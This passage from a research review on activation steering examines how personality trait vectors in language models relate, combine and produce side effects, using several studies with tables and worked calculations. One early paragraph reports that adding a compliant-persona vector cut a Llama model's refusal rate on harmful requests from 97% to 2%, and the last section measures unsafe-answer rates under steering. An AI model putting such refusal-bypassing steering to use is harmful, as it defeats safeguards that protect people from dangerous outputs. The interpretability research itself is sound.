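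After Hunter and colleagues removed the common drift, traits that were opposites in the behavioural analysis were no more opposed in activations than random pairs of traits. Of the six factors, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose finetuning changes four numbers in the activations. The first is the common drift, the second determines how kindly the model answers, and the other two reflect the subject matter of the training texts:

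$$\delta_{\text{kind}} = (3,\ 1,\ 4,\ 0), \qquad \delta_{\text{cruel}} = (3,\ -1,\ 0,\ 4)$$

The two models behave in exactly opposite ways, but their directions have a cosine of 0.31. Removing the drift lowers the cosine to −0.06, which makes the directions nearly orthogonal rather than opposite. The part that controls behaviour is too small a share of each direction to affect the angle much. Conversely, a small difference between two directions may have a large effect on the later layers.

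Zhong and Li found that their vector for a compliant persona had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama, so adding it did little to cancel refusal directly. Adding it still cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% to 2%, although more than half of the resulting answers were degenerate.

The activation test was also rather indirect. A model that has learned spite may differ from the original mainly when someone provokes it, and neutral prompts wouldn't reveal this. The supposed opposites weren't antonyms either. For example, honesty and utilitarian ethics behaved as opposites in the factor analysis, but nobody would expect their directions to be exactly opposite.

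*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) studied 385 scales between opposite traits, such as joyful to miserable, in Qwen2.5-7B. Each trait direction is the difference between the model's mean activations when it plays characters at the two ends of a scale, so anything common to both ends cancels out. The similarities between these directions had a correlation of 0.77 with the similarities between the same traits in millions of human ratings of fictional characters.

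Some of the agreement came from the prompts, which named characters whom people had rated as extreme on each trait. If the same characters rank highly on two traits, the prompts for those traits contain the same names and should produce similar activations. When Geng and colleagues left out the names, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on the 220 traits they could compare. A correlation of 0.64 still suggests that the model organises traits much as people do.

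Two components, corresponding to social warmth and intellectual competence, captured much of the variance among the 385 directions. Psychologists had already found a social and an intellectual version of "good" versus "bad" in people's impressions of one another. A good assistant should presumably be both warm and competent, but a model could move along one component without moving along the other.

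## Adding trait vectors together to steer a model

If "harmless" is roughly a weighted sum of "honest", "non-manipulative" and "caring", adding those three vectors to a model's activations should make the model more harmless in general. Most experiments with added vectors only check whether adding the vectors for two traits, such as "outgoing" and "compassionate", makes the model show both at once. A model could pass this easier test even if it had no broader concept made of those two traits.

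No published study appears to have run the harder test of adding vectors for narrow traits and comparing the resulting behaviour with that produced by an independently derived vector for a broader trait. The HEXACO formulas for sycophancy have not yet been tested this way. The experiment that steered with ten summed SAE features did compare the sum with the vector it was meant to reproduce, but the researchers had chosen the features for their closeness to that vector.

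### The nearest test of a sum

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, come closest. They used Carl Jung's eight psychological functions, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition. Jung's scheme is controversial among psychologists, and the team treats it only as a convenient set of labels. A language model wrote self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters. The model under study then played each character and filled in a questionnaire that scored the character on every function.

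The direction for one function is the difference in mean activations between the ten highest-scoring characters and the ten lowest-scoring ones, as the model answers five open-ended questions in character. For a pair of functions, Zai and colleagues added the two scores, ranked the characters by the total, and extracted a new direction in the same way. They did this for 12 pairs and fitted each joint direction as a weighted sum of its two single directions. They report the length of what was left over, which we can convert into the share of squared length explained:

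| Model | The pair's own two functions explain | Two unrelated functions explain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | about 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | about 38% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 93% | about 82% |

In Llama and Qwen, the right functions clearly fit better than the wrong ones. The 38% for unrelated functions suggests that all the directions share a component. Gemma's high figures are weaker evidence, because almost any two functions explained most of a joint direction, and half of the joint directions were close to only one of their two parts.

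However, the joint target was by definition the total of two scores. Characters with a high total often score high on at least one of the two functions, so some of the same characters probably helped determine both the joint and single directions, which would automatically improve the fit. A similar test of "good character" would need an independent overall rating of each character. Zai and colleagues also didn't steer with the fitted sums, so we don't know whether the missing 13 to 16% in Llama and Qwen matters for behaviour.

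### Arithmetic with Big Five traits

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most optimistic results on adding vectors. It uses the Big Five, a standard model of personality whose traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait has two opposite poles, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion, with one vector per pole, for ten in total. The vectors are differences in means, and a judge model scores from 0 to 100 how strongly a response shows a given pole.

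Scaling a vector changed the trait in the expected direction. At strengths of −1, 0, 1 and 2, the "outgoing" vector gave scores of 23.2, 45.4, 85.0 and 97.7. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" produced high extraversion and agreeableness on a personality questionnaire adapted into everyday scenarios. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness.

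They also checked whether the vectors' side effects add together. The "nervous" and "careless" vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.60, so making a model nervous should also make it somewhat careless. The table shows what happened when they added the "inventive" vector, the "nervous" vector, or both, at strength 1.

| Vectors added | Inventive score | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|---|
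| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

"Inventive" raised carelessness by 0.7 points and "nervous" raised it by 7.7. If the effects add, the combination should score 2.8 + 0.7 + 7.7 = 11.2, which matches the observed score. The other two scores were also within a point of the sums predicted this way.

This result is neat, but it is not a demanding test of whether the effects add. The "nervous" vector alone had already brought carelessness to 10.5, and the additive prediction was only 0.7 points away from that, so it was close to what we would expect if "inventive" had no effect on carelessness. The test was also easier because the team had chosen two nearly perpendicular vectors.

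Other figures in *PERSONA* don't add up so well. To see this, let $S(v)$ be a trait's score when we add the vector $v$. The interaction between two vectors is

$$I = S(v_1 + v_2) - S(v_1) - S(v_2) + S(0)$$

and it is zero if their effects add. For carelessness in the table, it is zero. But the simplest sum of all is a vector plus itself, and here the effects often don't add. One dose of "nervous" raised nervousness by 32.6 points, so two doses should give 78.2. The actual score was 96.8, an interaction of 18.6. Two doses of "careless" should give 164.8 on a scale that ends at 100.

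The "compassionate" vector has a similar problem. Subtracting it alone lowered the compassion score by 19.0 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. In a separate experiment, subtracting it while adding "outgoing" lowered agreeableness by only 5.7 points. If the two scores are comparable, the "outgoing" vector cancelled most of the effect. The "calm" and "dependable" vectors have a cosine of 0.75, so either would explain 56% of the other in a regression, although Feng and colleagues call the ten vectors approximately orthogonal.

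### An audit of 171 pairs

How typical is the success with "inventive" and "nervous"? Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, including evil, sycophantic, sarcastic, optimistic and conscientious. They first steered with each trait alone and recorded its best score on a scale from 0 to 100. Then they added both vectors of a pair at layer 20 and compared each trait's score with its best score alone. The outcome falls into one of three classes:

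- *Constructive*: both traits score at least 50, and neither falls by more than 20 points.
- *Dominant*: one trait still scores at least 50, while the other falls by more than 20 points.
- *Destructive*: both traits fall by more than 20 points.

Of the 171 pairs, 64 were constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive. Adding the vectors therefore preserved both traits in only 37% of pairs, even though showing two traits at once is the easier task.

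The outcome depended on how the model behaved without steering. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if it already scores at least 70 on average and steering adds at most 10 points. They call it steerable if it starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10. In this model, three of the 19 traits were natural and 16 were steerable.

| Kind of pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
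| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

All 40 destructive pairs consist of two steerable traits, and the authors describe natural traits as anchors. The definition of a destructive pair makes natural traits unlikely to appear in one. A steerable trait depends on its vector, so it can disappear if a second vector interferes. A natural trait is present even without its vector, so it will fall by more than 20 points only if the other vector actively suppresses it. The evidence is also limited, because all 51 pairs with a natural trait involve one of the same three traits.

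More surprisingly, most destructive pairs were not opposites. Their vectors had an average cosine of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. Examples include angry with evil and evil with sarcastic, which are compatible traits. If cancellation were the main cause, the destructive pairs should have had negative cosines.

Excessive strength is a more likely explanation for at least some of them. The audit added both vectors at a strength of 2.5, the highest used in the single-trait tests. The sum of two equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.24 is 57% longer than either one, so the audit pushed the model harder than any of those tests did. A model that has stopped writing sensible text will score low on both traits, even if the traits are compatible. Repeating the audit at lower strengths, and with random vectors of the same length as each sum, would show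 how many of the 40 pairs really conflict. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random vectors in this way.

### Why sums of vectors go wrong

Part of the problem is plain geometry. Take two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, such as (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). Their sum is (1.5, 0.87), and its length is

$$\|v_1 + v_2\| = \sqrt{1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.5} = 1.73$$

If they were perpendicular, it would be 1.41. The difference arises because the sum contains whatever the two vectors share twice. Each trait's reading also goes up by 1.5, although adding its own vector alone would raise it by 1. Vectors that point partly in opposite directions have the reverse problem:

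| Cosine between the two vectors | Length of their sum | Increase in each trait's reading |
|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.5 |

Real trait vectors can partly oppose or partly align with each other. In a small Llama model, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". At one layer, the longest trait vector was also 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors with that length ratio are perpendicular, their sum has a cosine of 0.94 with the longer one and only 0.34 with the shorter, so the model would mostly show the longer vector's trait.

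The traits that might make up a broad evaluative concept are especially likely to overlap. In the finetuning study that tracked seven traits, the cosines between the four desirable ones averaged 0.38 in one model. Adding four unit vectors with that pairwise cosine gives a vector of length 2.93, compared with 2 if they were orthogonal, and raises each trait's reading by 2.14 instead of 1. A researcher who adds honesty, care and two other virtues, each at the strength that worked alone, will therefore overshoot.

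Overshooting matters because most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer's computation, so adding a large vector weakens everything else in the stream. Suppose the activation has length 10, and we add a perpendicular vector of the same length. After rescaling, the original content has 71% of its former strength. If we add two such vectors with a cosine of 0.5 between them, it has only 50%. That content includes the user's question and what the model has written so far, which may help explain why strongly steered models lose track of the conversation.

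The direction of a steering vector matters too. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) splits each vector into a part that lies within the space of the model's activations on ordinary prompts and a part outside it. The part outside may make the output incoherent, so the method tries to minimise it and keep the rest. When a researcher adds several vectors, the parts outside that space add up as well.

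Even a sum of moderate length can behave unexpectedly, because the later layers are non-linear. Suppose a later layer makes the model hostile only when a certain reading passes 1.5. If two vectors each raise this reading from 0 to 1, neither will make the model hostile alone, but adding both will. Perpendicular vectors can also behave unexpectedly. The experiments on categories of harm showed that adding a vector perpendicular to the general harm direction at one layer can change the activations along the general harm direction a few layers later.

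### Ways of combining vectors

Can a better method of combining vectors solve these problems? Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared four methods on users' writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhyme or rhetorical questions. They tuned a strength and a layer for each preference separately, then combined the vectors in one of these ways:

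- *Orthogonalised*: remove from the second vector its component along the first, then add the two at their tuned strengths.
- *Different layers*: add each vector at its own tuned layer.
- *Tuned mean*: multiply each vector by its tuned strength and take the average.
- *Unit norm*: scale every vector to length 1, take the average, and multiply it by one common strength.

The table shows the results of steering Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward two preferences at once. Each cell gives the average score for expressing the two preferences, followed by a score for coherence, both out of 100. When steered one at a time, the preferences averaged about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

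| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 / 36.8 | 56.5 / 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 / 40.5 | 53.0 / 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 / 47.9 | 52.3 / 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 / 97.0 | 46.2 / 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 / 75.9 | 49.2 / 87.6 |

Every method scored at least 15 points lower on expression than steering for one preference. Only the unit-norm method kept coherence above the team's threshold of 75. The first three rows partly overlap, because the orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods are the same as the different-layers method whenever the two preferences have different tuned layers.

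The orthogonalised method also raises the two traits unequally. In the example with a cosine of 0.5, removing the first vector from the second leaves (0, 0.87). Adding the first vector back gives (1, 0.87), which raises the first trait's reading by 1 and the second's by 1.25. If the second vector is removed from the first instead, the first trait's reading rises by 1.25 and the second's by 1. Multiplying each original vector by two thirds before adding them raises both readings by exactly 1.

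With up to four preferences at once, expression fell further under every method, and under most methods the model no longer expressed the preferences at all. Averaging accounts for some of this decline under the unit-norm method. The average of $n$ perpendicular vectors gives each trait $1/n$ of the common strength, so going from two traits to four halves the strength of each. This weaker steering probably also explains why coherence improved as the team added preferences. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength with the number of traits, which gives a developer another setting to tune.

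Ghasemi and colleagues avoid much of the trouble with length by rotating the activation. Their method finds the small subspace that contains the target traits' vectors, then rotates the part of the activation in that subspace toward a combined target, keeping its length the same. It does this only at tokens whose activations point away from at least one of the traits. They tested the method on deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy, which are closer to evaluative concepts than rhyme is. The figures below are average gains over the unsteered Llama-3.2-3B on a scale from 0 to 10.

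| Traits steered at once | Plain addition | Rotation method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.83 |

Gains shrank with both methods, but much more slowly with rotation. We can't attribute this difference to rotation alone, because the method also adds a small extra push and intervenes throughout the model, whereas additive methods usually intervene at only a few layers. The authors suspect that intervening at so many layers is the main advantage. Additive methods can't easily do the same, because their pushes accumulate across layers.

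Another possibility is that different traits need to be steered at different layers. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) write in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that an earlier attempt to sum several vectors at one layer largely failed, while a small experiment that added two vectors at separate layers worked. They tested the second approach in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One combination made the model answer English questions briefly and in another language. Language steering worked best in early layers, and conciseness steering worked best in middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14.

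They conclude that adding vectors together can work if each one is added at the layer where it works best. But the results for combining language and conciseness vectors are mixed. On average, the combination generally did worse than asking the model for a short answer in the other language, and its results varied a lot between languages. Qwen2.5-14B handled most languages well, while Llama-3.1-8B did worst. The main experiments never add both vectors at the same layer, so they don't show how much using separate layers helped.

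Kang and colleagues link the weaker results to a slight overlap between the language and conciseness vectors in late layers. That link is doubtful because they injected neither vector in those layers. The overlap was larger for languages that need more tokens, so it may reflect the length of the text more than its style.

Adding vectors at separate layers can't remove overlap altogether, because the residual stream at layer 14 still contains most of what a researcher added at layer 6, unless the layers in between have cancelled it. The two studies that used separate layers also spaced them differently. Subbiah and colleagues chose between layers 16 and 20, and when two preferences had the same best layer, they moved one vector down by a single layer. Layers this close together provide little test of whether vectors interfere less when added at different depths.

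Successful combinations often involve traits with little in common. For example, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, added combined vectors at every layer and got dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. Content and style can probably vary independently much more easily than honesty and care can, so we can't learn much from such results about the sums that "harmless" would require.

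### Side effects

Steering with a vector usually changes more than the trait the vector is named after. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures these side effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers steer one of three target behaviours (bias, harmful output and hallucination) and also test behaviours they didn't target, such as sycophancy, commonsense morality and reasoning. The benchmark scores five steering methods on effectiveness and entanglement. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so raising accuracy from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, because it gains 20 of a possible 40 points. Entanglement is how much the scores for other behaviours shift.

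Both measures depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour, and poor combinations caused severe entanglement. A developer therefore can't assume that the side effects of an "honesty" vector found in one model will hold in another.

Siu and colleagues steered toward one behaviour at a time. If effects add, as they did for carelessness in *PERSONA*, then a sum of three vectors has the side effects of all three. This complicates the harder test of whether a sum reproduces a broader trait. Suppose that adding "honest" and "caring" makes a model refuse more dangerous requests. The two traits together might make up harmlessness, or the refusals might be a side effect of one of them. A researcher would have to steer with each vector alone to tell which. Even if only the sum worked, it might not be the model's own representation of harmlessness, since quite different vectors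 can have similar effects on a model's behaviour.

Feng and colleagues did part of such an experiment by adding each of their ten vectors separately to Qwen2.5-7B and measuring how often the model gave unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests.

| Vector added | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 25.3% |
| Compassionate | 24.1% |
| Dependable | 24.9% |
| Self-interested | 25.9% |
| Nervous | 21.1% |
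| Consistent (prefers routine and tradition) | 20.5% |
| Careless | 29.1% |
| Inventive | 29.8% |

The vectors with the clearest moral content hardly changed the rate. The vectors for nervousness and a liking for routine reduced it more than the compassion vector did, though few people would list those traits as parts of harmlessness. This is only weak evidence against compassion being a component of harmlessness, because the model already scored 90.8 out of 100 for compassion and the vector added just 5 points. Testing a model that starts out indifferent to other people would better show whether compassion makes a model less harmful.
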